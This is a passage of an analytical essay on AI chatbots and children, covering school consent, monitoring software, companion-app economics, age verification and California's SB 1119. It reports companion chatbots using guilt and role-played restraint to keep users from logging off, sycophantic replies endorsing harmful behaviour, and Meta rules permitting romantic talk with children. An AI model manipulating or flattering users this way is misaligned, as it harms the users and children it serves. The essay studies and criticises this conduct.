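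Teachers who do research on their own pupils have a similar problem with voluntary assent. Ethics boards commonly ask them to have a colleague collect the assent forms, to avoid learning who declined until the marks are in, and to give pupils who decline something equally useful to do. Pupils rarely get comparable protections when a class uses an AI tutor. A 12-year-old who refuses to open the tutor may lose marks or have to explain himself in front of 30 classmates, so using it doesn't show that he agreed to it.

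The child's lack of choice hardly matters for the lesson itself, since schools don't ask whether he agrees to learn fractions either. The school can fairly require a lesson that benefits him at minimal risk, but that doesn't justify requiring features that serve somebody else. It should not make him switch on memory, talk about his feelings, or let the vendor keep records of his mistakes to improve its product.

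A reasonable test for these extras is whether a shy pupil could say no without losing marks or time, or being embarrassed. A setting that is off by default and that he can change in private probably passes, but a teacher asking the class whether anyone objects does not.

### Software that reads what pupils write

Many schools also use monitoring software that pupils cannot decline. Gaggle, one of the best-known products, scans the documents, emails and messages in pupils' school accounts for signs of suicide, violence or abuse, and alerts the school. Some competing products also scan conversations with chatbots.

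The best public figures come from records that the Associated Press obtained in 2025. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle's software raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. Over 200 were false alarms about homework. Photography pupils had to explain pictures that the software had wrongly flagged as nudity. The remaining third, about 400 alerts, is a respectable share when the danger is rare, but an alert can justify talking to a pupil even if no one's life is at risk.

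In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric hospitalisations. Some of those pupils may be alive because of an alert and others may have had a frightening night in hospital for nothing, but the count doesn't show how many were in each group. Overreacting to an alert can do serious harm. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke that the software had flagged, and she spent the night in jail.

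RAND reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found no research that had comprehensively examined whether school monitoring software prevents suicides. Schools buy it partly to protect pupils and partly, presumably, because they fear being blamed for missing a warning. That fear is likely to lead to too many alerts. The files can also leak, as they did when the school district in Vancouver, Washington, accidentally released almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents to reporters who had asked for records about the software.

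If a school uses software to scan pupils' accounts, it should tell them which accounts the software reads, during what hours, and who gets the alerts, so that they can at least take a private worry somewhere else. Where possible, the alerts should go first to a trained counsellor rather than a police officer.

### Los Angeles buys a chatbot

In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot with the face of a cartoon sun. The superintendent presented it as a personal assistant that would draw on each pupil's records to explain grades, find resources and encourage attendance. The district had agreed to pay up to $6 million over five years to AllHere, a small start-up whose earlier product sent automated text messages about absences.

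AllHere furloughed most of its staff within about three months, and the district, which had paid roughly $3 million, switched off the chatbot. A former senior engineer at AllHere told the education news site The 74 that the company had put pupils' personal information into prompts that did not need it and had sent many requests to servers abroad, against the district's rules. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors. They alleged that she claimed $3.7 million in revenue for 2020, when the company had earned about $11,000.

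Ed does not seem to have injured any pupil, and any customer can lose out when a start-up fails. The flaws in how the district made its decision are more instructive. The district chose the product, promoted it as a national first and controlled the pupils' data, so the officials who should have asked hard questions had also staked their reputations on the launch. When parents sign a permission form in those circumstances, they learn what the district hopes the product will do.

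### How a chatbot earns its money

Character.ai's bankruptcy has revealed details of its finances. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) draws on a sworn declaration by the company's chief executive. The app had about 12 million monthly users, and active users spent around 120 minutes a day on it. By August 2026, subscriptions brought in $2.8 million a month. Adverts, which the company introduced in mid-2025, brought in another $2.5 million, five times as much as 13 months earlier.

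Each source of income rewards something different.

| Source of income | What increases it | How it can work against a child |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | More time in the app | The chatbot has a reason to prolong the conversation |
| Subscriptions | Reluctance to cancel | Attachment to a persona becomes a reason to keep paying |
| In-app purchases | Wanting something now | A character can make a gift or an upgrade feel personal |
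| Data | More disclosure | Probing questions and long memory become valuable |
| School contracts | Renewal by administrators | Usage charts may matter more than learning |

Long conversations can lose a vendor money, because it pays for the computing behind every reply. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026. That is about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) called companion apps a lucrative use of AI, but that was not true of Character.AI. But losses don't make a vendor safer. Character.AI responded to its losses partly by adding adverts and then in-app purchases, both of which give a company more reason to keep people in the app.

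A vendor that fails may also try to sell its users' data. Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, reports that the accounts on offer belonged to about 21 million users, at least 2.1 million of them minors. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that the company had promised never to sell users' data, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, recounts that one of the company's therapist characters had told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me".

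On 2 December Character.ai announced a winning bid of more than $32 million for its platform. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer. A judge is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

The promise answers the main objection, but it has gaps. A 19-year-old who confided in a character at 16 now has an adult account, and the company did not exclude adults' old chats. The buyer also gets the AI models. Kentucky has alleged in a lawsuit that the company repurposed users' data to fine-tune its model, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. If that data included children's chats, the buyer may get traces of them in the model. A parent can ask a vendor to delete a transcript, but Addae and colleagues point out that data is much harder to remove once a model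 has been trained on it.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

The best evidence that companion apps pressure users to stay comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). The researchers had a language model play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then wrote something like "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each of six apps and checked them for tactics such as guilt, hints of something the user would miss, and role-played physical restraint.

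| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

In an experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built for the study and then said goodbye. Those who got a neutral farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Even the least effective tactic, a plea that the chatbot existed only for the user, kept people for 42 seconds.

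Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained much of why people stayed. In a sample of those who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go, and many were just being polite to the machine.

The audit doesn't prove that any vendor planned this. A model trained on romantic fiction may produce clingy replies without being instructed to, and a character's creator may have written it to be needy. But the tactic never appeared in 200 attempts with Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, so a vendor can evidently avoid it. The tactic may not even be profitable, because De Freitas and colleagues found in a later experiment that it made people more inclined to quit the app.

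Nobody under 18 took part in the study. An extra minute or so of conversation is a small harm to an adult, but it could be worse for a 13-year-old who should be asleep, especially as many children treat chatbots as social beings and have learned that it is rude to walk away from someone who is talking. This is an inference, but chatbots should still say goodbye when a child does, because vendors lose nothing legitimate by it.

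### Why flattery lasts

Sycophancy is harder to remove because users like it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the state's chatbot bill, describes Stanford research by Myra Cheng and colleagues. They found that chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour by the user 49% more often than people did. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use it again.

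The participants were adults, so the size of the effect in adolescents is unknown. Still, the pattern is worrying for a 14-year-old who asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her best friend. An agreeable answer might end the friendship, though the vendor might lose a user if the system answers honestly.

Greed only partly explains why chatbots flatter. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so even a charity with no adverts could end up with a chatbot that flatters its users. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had pleased the users who tried it first. A vendor that serves children shouldn't use their approval or return visits as its main measure of quality. It could instead have teachers and psychologists grade replies about ordinary quarrels, and count how often the chatbot disagrees when it should.

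### Meta's internal rules

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. The rules allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, and one sample reply listed as acceptable praised the body of an 8-year-old. But they forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

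Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and deleted them. Attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions then warned about a dozen AI companies. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) accuses Meta of approving "sexualized roleplay" with children as young as eight, which goes somewhat further than the passages Reuters quoted.

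The document doesn't show how often a chatbot flirted with a child, or that anyone at Meta wanted it to. Reuters did report, citing people who had been in the meetings, that Mark Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. The rules are so damaging because several departments reviewed them and let them stand, which is a strong argument against leaving the judgement to a vendor's own staff.

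### What the FTC has asked

In September 2025 the FTC ordered OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, xAI, Snap and Character.ai to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and adolescents. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the FTC also asked how the companies make money from engagement, approve characters, and use what people tell the chatbots.

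These are the right questions, and only the companies can answer them. But as of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings. That is slow but not unusual, since its similar study of social media and video services took nearly four years. Members of Congress backed the inquiry in a March 2026 letter, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), and urged the FTC to act against toy sellers who claim educational benefits without evidence. In September the agency opened a broader investigation into the safety of AI systems, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). This investigation is separate and could end without any answer about children.

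### Safeguards that cost money

Vendors reply that their interests and the child's coincide in the long run, because an app nobody trusts will fail. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it would rather judge ChatGPT by whether people do what they came to do than by how long they spend on it. When it began testing adverts in early 2026, it promised not to show any to users it knows or predicts to be under 18.

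Such statements are easy to make, but some of the decisions behind them involved sacrifices. OpenAI gives up advertising income from adolescents for as long as it keeps its promise. Meta suspended adolescents' access to its AI characters in January 2026 while it worked on parental controls. Character.ai went further by ending open-ended chat for minors. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called this step "more conservative than our peers".

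Meta and Character.ai acted under pressure from lawsuits, legislators or the press, which suggests that pressure works. It would be wrong to blame Character.ai's bankruptcy on protecting children. Its chief executive cited "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, but he also told the court that the company had always struggled to make a profit. That includes the years when minors could chat freely.

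The trust argument is strongest for a tutor whose buyers can measure learning. It is weak for a companion because a lonely 15-year-old may trust the product most when it is doing the most harm.

### Permission from someone with a stake

Researchers at Willowbrook offered some parents a place for their child in their research unit when the rest of the institution was full. Since then, research ethics has developed several ways of handling permission given in return for a reward or by someone with a stake in the decision. None of them binds chatbot vendors, and the last two columns are extrapolations.

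| Tool | For a school | For a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on inducement | No free licences in exchange for pupils' data, and no marks for time spent | No streaks, coins or gifts for coming back, and no discount for sharing chats |
| Declared interests | Publish the price, any free trial and officials' ties to the vendor | Tell parents in one sentence how the product makes money |
| Independent advocate | Someone outside the district who can speak for pupils | Access to complaints and to the plans for new features |

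The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation has the strictest rule on inducement, forbidding any incentive to the child or parents beyond compensation for expenses and lost earnings. American review boards usually allow a small thank-you, such as a toy or a voucher. COPPA already places a narrow limit on inducements to young children by barring vendors from making a game or prize depend on the child giving more data than the activity needs. A wider rule would have to separate rewards for learning from rewards for continued use. A gold star for mastering fractions is harmless, but one for logging in 30 days in a row trains a habit that mainly benefits the vendor.

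Declaring a conflict of interest is easier but less effective. US researchers with public health funding must report significant financial interests to their institution, which must then manage any conflict. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that advisers who disclosed a conflict gave more biased advice, and that the people they advised did not discount it enough. Ethics boards also bar members from reviewing studies in which they have a conflicting interest. A school district could similarly exclude the official who negotiated the contract from deciding whether the tutor is safe.

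The independent advocate, which section 46.409 requires for some wards of the state, is the most ambitious tool. The advocate serves in addition to the guardian, needs relevant experience, and must agree to act in the child's best interests for as long as the child takes part. The advocate must have no other tie to the research, the researchers or the organisation responsible for the child. One person may act for several children, which makes advocates affordable for a school district.

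A district's advocate might be a paediatric nurse or a children's lawyer. They would read the contract before the district signed it, talk to pupils without teachers present, and be able to suspend a feature while a complaint is investigated. They should give priority to pupils in foster care or group homes, who may have no parent to object for them.

The court in Character.ai's bankruptcy ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who will advise it on how a sale would affect users' privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). This is a limited precedent for a school advocate, because the ombudsman is appointed only after a company goes bankrupt, considers only privacy and cannot stop the sale. A school advocate would need to start work before pupils begin using a system.

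It is also easier to require advocates than to appoint them. In 2005 the Associated Press reported on foster children whom New York City had allowed into trials of AIDS drugs. City policy called for each child to have an independent advocate, but only 142 of the 465 had one. A district that decides to have an advocate should publish the advocate's name and give pupils a way to reach them, so that anyone can see whether the post is empty.

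## Can a system know that it is talking to a child?

Any rule that applies only to children depends on telling them apart from adults. An AI tutor that a school buys comes with a class list, and a company that sells a talking bear can assume that a child is using it. The vendor of a general assistant has no such list and can't make that assumption. Its users include 11-year-olds who typed in a false birthday and adults who want help with their child's homework.

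### Six ways to establish age

| Method | Data it needs | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A typed birth date | The child types a different one |
| Identity document | A photo of the document, often with a selfie to match | The user has no document, or thieves steal the stored copy |
| Facial age estimation | A live image of the face | A 17-year-old looks 25, or a 30-year-old looks 20 |
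| Signal from the device or app store | An age entered when someone sets up the account | The entry is false, or the family shares a tablet |
| Prediction from behaviour | Account history, hours of use, topics of conversation | The child writes like an adult |
| Cryptographic proof | A credential from a body that has already checked the person's age | An adult lends the phone to a child |

Regulators in Britain, the European Union and the United States no longer accept a typed birth date as proof of age. It is still useful when it indicates that the user is a child, because someone who says they are 12 has little reason to lie.

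Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires a device's operating system, rather than each app, to ask for the user's age at account setup. When the user downloads and opens an app, its developer must request a signal that places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's bracket. The signal is reliable only if the age was entered correctly, though a parent often enters it for a young child. A chatbot that runs in a web browser may get no signal, so its vendor needs another way to check age. California's proposed rules would accept face scans, identity documents and cryptographic proofs.

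Of the ways to check age, a cryptographic proof reveals the least about the user. A government office or bank that has already seen someone's documents puts a digitally signed record of their birth date on their phone. When a chatbot asks about age, the record stays on the phone, which sends a mathematical proof that, for example, the birth date is at least 18 years ago and was signed by an issuer the chatbot's vendor trusts. The vendor can verify the proof but cannot work out the birth date or name from it. To prove that a user is 13 to 15, the phone shows that the birth date is at least 13 but less than 16 years ago. Until someone issues these records to children, though, only adults can prove their age this way, and the vendor has to treat everyone else as a possible child.

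### How accurate are face scans?

*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes the process in four steps. The software finds the face, checks that it belongs to a living person and not a printed photograph, estimates an age, and compares the estimate with a threshold. Because the estimates are imprecise, vendors usually set the threshold well above the legal limit. For a limit of 18, the software typically lets through only people it estimates to be at least 25 and sends the rest to a second check, such as a document scan.

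The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public test of software that estimates age from photographs of faces. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the first round, which covered six algorithms and about 11 million official photographs. On a set of visa photographs, the best algorithm was wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best in 2014. Error rates differed widely between groups. One algorithm judged 6% of 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe to be 25 or older, compared with 84% of those born in West Africa.

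Newer algorithms do better. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark* reports that in February 2026 the lowest average error for West African men was 2.5 years. Average error is a different measure from the rate of wrongly passed 17-year-olds, so this doesn't prove that the gap in that rate has closed. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in NIST's May 2026 results, the best algorithm passed 1.7% of minors as 25 or older.

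A high age threshold is awkward for a chatbot. With a threshold of 25, even a perfect age-estimation algorithm would send every 18- to 24-year-old to a second check, and a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic economists found that people aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of all adult messages to ChatGPT. Raising the threshold catches more minors but also challenges more adults. When NIST raised it from 25 to 31, one algorithm's rate of passing minors fell from 2.9% to 0.3%, but the share of adults it wrongly challenged rose from 8% to 20%.

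Face scans are much worse at distinguishing between children of different ages. In results NIST published in October 2024, an algorithm from Yoti, a British company, correctly placed 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in that age range, but also placed about 8% of 8- to 12-year-olds in it, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. Ambrose cites Yoti's success rate of 99.3% with 13- to 17-year-olds, but that is the share recognised as under 25, which is a far easier test. A standard that gives a 9-year-old, a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old different rights therefore can't rely on face scans alone.

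NIST also runs its tests on stored photographs, without disguises or make-up. In 2025 some British users got past a face check on the chat app Discord by showing it a video game character.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI first predicts a ChatGPT user's age. Users have to show their face or a document only if they dispute the result or, in some cases, if OpenAI requires it. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about. When OpenAI isn't confident of a user's age, it gives them the safer version of ChatGPT.

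Since August 2026 that version has been ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes stronger limits on sexual and violent content, a ban on romantic language, and reminders that discourage pupils from copying homework answers. An adult whom the model wrongly classifies as a teenager can send a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Persona gives OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age and deletes the selfie or document within seven days. The model keeps updating its predictions, so an adult can be moved to the teen version after months of using the ordinary one.

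OpenAI says its predictions are "not perfect" but does not appear to have published any error rates. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* relays the only public figure, from a Wall Street Journal report that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, applies this rate to roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, which would mean 12 million were misclassified. The real number was probably lower, because adolescents who give their true age at sign-up get the protections anyway. The 12% rate also describes an early version of the predictor.

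Cases where a system mistakes an adult for a child are harder to count. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults got stuck in the teen version and saw having to prove their age as an invasion of privacy. These complaints show that the problem exists, but the share of adults affected could be 0.5% or 10%.

OpenAI's system sorts people only into adults and minors, so even if it correctly classifies an 11-year-old who has lied about her age as a minor, she would presumably get a version designed for adolescents.

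### One million users

Suppose an assistant has one million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. Its age predictor catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It misses 10,000 minors and restricts 45,000 adults. Two-thirds of the 135,000 people it flags are minors. Each of the other rows in the table changes one part of this example. All the rates are illustrative.

| Case | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Share of restricted users who are minors |
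|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 10,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| Stricter predictor that catches 97% of minors and flags 15% of adults | 3,000 | 135,000 | 42% |
| Main predictor, but only 20,000 of the users are minors | 2,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| No predictor; everyone gets the child-safe version | 0 | 900,000 | 10% |

The stricter predictor protects 7,000 more minors but restricts 90,000 more adults, or about 13 adults for each extra minor. Giving everyone the child-safe version protects all 10,000 minors the main predictor misses, but restricts about 86 adults for each of them.

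Who the 10,000 are matters as much as their number. A face scan makes most of its mistakes near the age threshold, so the minors it misses tend to be the oldest. A predictor that relies on behaviour may make different mistakes. A 13-year-old who writes at one in the morning about loneliness and her parents' divorce could easily look like an adult to it, even though she needs the protections more than most.

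### The child-safe version for everyone

Eichen and Leong explain that California's SB 1119 will require companion chatbot vendors to take this approach unless they determine every user's age. Whether 86 adults per extra minor is too many depends on what the adults lose. Nobody loses much if a chatbot stops pleading with people who say goodbye, or responds properly when someone mentions being hit. But a novelist may be unable to get help with a violent chapter, and an adult who enjoys a romantic persona would lose it altogether.

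A 1957 precedent limits how much further a state's requirements can go. In *Butler v. Michigan*, the US Supreme Court struck down a law against selling books that might corrupt the young, because it left adults with only what was fit for children. A vendor may still choose to offer everyone the same cautious product.

A vendor would do better to give everyone the protections that barely inconvenience adults, and ask for proof of age only when someone wants a feature that children shouldn't have. If one adult in 20 wanted erotic role-play, 45,000 people would have to prove their age, as many as the predictor wrongly flags in the main example. But these people would be doing so to get a feature they had asked for, and a 13-year-old whom the predictor missed would still have most of the protections.

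### Privacy, free speech and the courts

Ambrose objects that identity checks exclude adults who have no documents and those who won't give up their anonymity. A woman asking how to leave a violent husband has good reason not to want her passport linked to that conversation. Promises to delete documents only help if companies honor them and nobody steals the documents first. In October 2025 Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which it had collected to settle disputes about age. Age prediction avoids collecting documents from most people, but it requires software to draw conclusions about everyone from their conversations.

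OpenAI acknowledged that its age-verification plans were a "privacy compromise for adults" but called them "a worthy tradeoff", according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* ranks adolescents' safety above privacy and freedom. That is a reason to accept some loss of privacy, but no more than checking age requires. A vendor has no good reason to insist on a passport if a cryptographic proof of age is available.

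US courts have recently been more willing to allow age checks. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages. It reasoned that states may keep such material from minors and that the burden on adults is incidental. That reasoning would probably cover a chatbot built for erotic role-play, but it fits a general assistant less well, since most of what a general assistant writes is lawful for a 15-year-old to read.

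Appeals courts have since sided with states on social media, where much of the content is also lawful for minors. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio, a decision that Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt attributes to "moral panic". In October the Eleventh Circuit rejected a challenge to a Georgia law (Reason, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law*, 2026). The law requires platforms to verify every user's age and get a parent's permission before anyone under 16 opens an account (MediaPost, *Court Lifts Block On Georgia Parental Consent Law*, 2026). Florida can also keep enforcing its age limits (McConvey, *Florida can continue to enforce age-based restrictions on social media*, 2026).

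The Supreme Court has let Texas enforce a broader law while opponents challenge it. The law requires app stores to verify users' ages (Cortright, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Texas Enforce Law*) and block minors from downloading apps without a parent's consent (Law360, *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand*). Critics say this makes app stores responsible for policing minors' access to protected speech.

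States sometimes lose these cases. In June 2026 a federal judge blocked Nebraska's rules on age verification and parental consent because they probably violated the rights of both users and companies. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) adds that the judge left in place a requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor a child's account. None of these cases was about a chatbot, and some rulings apply only while a lawsuit continues. Still, a vendor that expects judges to strike down age checks for chatbots takes a considerable risk.

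### Acting on weak cues

In a new account, the only sign of age may be a remark about homework or some childish spelling. KIDBench found that models answered children better when a question contained such a clue, which is a reason to use these clues. But they can be much weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose that 30% of the 100,000 minors mention their own homework, and 3% of the 900,000 adults do, many of them at college. That makes 30,000 minors and 27,000 adults, so a user who mentions homework is only slightly more likely than not to be a minor. If 40% of minors and 20% of adults make frequent spelling mistakes, more than four in five users who make them are adults, many of whom will have dyslexia or be writing in a second language.

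A chatbot should therefore change its behaviour on weak cues when a mistake would do little harm. It can use plainer words, drop a flirtatious tone, or mention a school nurse as well as a doctor. If someone asks how many sleeping pills are safe to take before a maths test, it should ask how old they are before it discusses doses. It should not lock the account, demand a passport or alert a parent because of a spelling mistake. Several cues over many conversations can justify moving the account to the child-safe version, provided an adult can easily reverse the decision.

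A plain statement such as "I'm 12" is strong evidence that the user is a child, and the chatbot should act on it immediately. But many state laws protect minors only when the vendor knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. This gives vendors a financial reason not to ask users their age or look for such statements.

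## Who checks the vendor?

A vendor that promises to watch for signs that a user is a child, or to stop flattering her, usually also decides whether it has kept the promise. Researchers who study children must answer to an ethics board, which can suspend or end a study. If the risk is more than minimal, the board normally reviews the study at least once a year after approving it. Researchers must also promptly report any unanticipated problem, which HHS guidance defines as something unexpected, at least possibly related to the study, and a sign that the risk is greater than previously thought. The sponsor of a new drug has seven days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about an unexpected death that the drug may have caused.

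Large trials often add a data monitoring committee, a group of outsiders who see the results as they come in. In the FEAST trial, Kathryn Maitland and colleagues tested rapid drips of fluid on severely ill children in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. Hospitals in richer countries used this treatment routinely. In January 2011, after 3,141 children had enrolled, the committee told the researchers to stop enrolling more. Within 48 hours, about 10.5% of the children who got the fluid had died, compared with 7.3% of those who did not, a difference too small for a doctor at a bedside to notice.

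This oversight sometimes fails. Some ethics boards are commercial firms that the sponsor chooses and pays. In 2009 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office sent three of them a plan to test a made-up surgical gel. Two rejected the plan and one approved it. The investigators also registered a made-up ethics board with the government.

### Who Adam's Law covers, and from when

The nearest American equivalent for chatbots is California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Legislators changed the bill substantially over the summer, and some summaries still list duties they removed, so the reliable source is the chaptered text, the version that became law.

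The law applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to users in California. It uses SB 243's definition, which depends on what a system can do, so it will probably cover some general assistants, as Eichen and Leong point out. It does not cover customer-service bots, stand-alone voice assistants, some video-game characters, or chatbots that colleges offer only for education. Schools have no such exemption, so a homework helper that chats about a pupil's day and remembers it could count as a companion, though a fractions tutor that keeps no memory of each pupil does not.

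A vendor that excludes children only has to establish its users' ages and publish how it does so, while one that admits children takes on all the other duties. A vendor that gives everyone the children's protections instead of checking ages must apply the children's time limits to adults until it actually knows they are adults.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The law takes effect, apparently including the duty to determine age |
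| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, default settings, crisis protocol, conduct limits, and limits on data and advertising |
| 1 January 2028 | The attorney general's complaints system; deadline for vendors to test their safety controls on children and parents |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of large vendors; only registered auditors may carry them out |
| 1 January 2032 | Smaller vendors lose their exemption from audits |

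SB 1119 also repeals the parts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) that require vendors to give known minors AI notices and reminders every three hours, and to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. The repeal has no delayed date, so these duties appear to end on 1 January 2027, six months before their replacements start. During those six months, vendors will still need a protocol for suicidal users and a notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. The gap looks like a drafting oversight, and a short bill could close it.

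### What a vendor must do

From July 2027, a vendor must assess the risks to children before it releases a new companion chatbot or materially changes an existing one. The assessment covers four kinds of harm: foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm "to a reasonable child", highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The vendor must name the public benchmarks it consulted and, if it ran no other tests, justify that decision. This is useful because a vendor could otherwise rely on a benchmark that gives a high score to a chatbot that refuses everything. The vendor must then take measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it found.

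The vendor does not have to show that the chatbot benefits children, send the assessment to anyone, or wait for an answer. According to the digests published by CalMatters (2026), an earlier version of the bill included a general duty not to expose minors to an unreasonable risk, but legislators removed it.

Every child starts with memory and push notifications off. Sessions are limited to one hour, and daily use to two hours across all of a vendor's companion chatbots. These settings apply without anyone signing up, so they cover a 14-year-old in a group home. Only a parent with a linked account can change them, which has the disadvantage that a 17-year-old cannot. For 16- and 17-year-olds, an awkward clause seems to let a vendor turn memory on by default if it has controls that stop old conversations from feeding dangerous topics. Unlike New York's act, the law does not forbid a chatbot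 from remembering information the vendor needs to keep a child safe, so it may take into account that a girl was suicidal last week.

The July version of the bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed would have required vendors, by default, to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours. The final law stops the chatbot from using old conversations but lets the vendor keep them.

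Legislators also softened the rules on telling parents. The July version would have required a vendor to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any of the four harms. The final law's requirement applies only to a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, and it sets no number of hours. The vendor may either notify the linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach the 988 crisis line. A vendor that notifies the parent must tell the child, and it may not send the notice where doing so risks serious harm to the child. The bill authors' press release overstates the duty by describing notice to a parent as required in these cases.

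If a vendor knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, a second rule requires it to notify a parent "if practicable" and to keep the relevant records for at least three years. This rule has no exception for a dangerous parent. A vendor could perhaps argue that notifying a violent father isn't practicable, but legislators would do better to repeat the exception.

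The law also requires vendors to take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, suggesting that the child needs to return often, and helping the child get round parental controls. It covers praise only when it is "disproportionate to the context", so a chatbot could probably tell the girl who eats alone that it took courage to write about it. Because the law requires only reasonable measures, one bad reply does not automatically break it, though it might in New York.

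Chatbots may not try to diagnose or treat a child unless they are designed for that purpose, regulated by the FDA as medical devices, and covered by federal health-privacy law. This will probably keep many therapy apps away from Californian minors. The list lets a chatbot give a child information about abuse but doesn't require it to respond when a child discloses abuse, which is a serious omission.

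Vendors may not sell what a child reveals, and may use it only to run the service, protect users and obey the law. They may not target adverts with personal details from a chat, but they may show labelled adverts based on the child's age, rough location and device, and on any interest in products the child expressed in that session. A girl who writes that she wants new trainers may see adverts for trainers, but she should not see an advert aimed at lonely girls because she wrote that she is lonely. The ban on selling data starts too late to affect the auction of Character.ai.

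### The audits

Existing vendors must complete their first audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years after that. They also need an audit before any major change that their own assessment shows to be riskier for children. Vendors with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.ai, whose chatbots helped prompt these laws, would have been far below that threshold.

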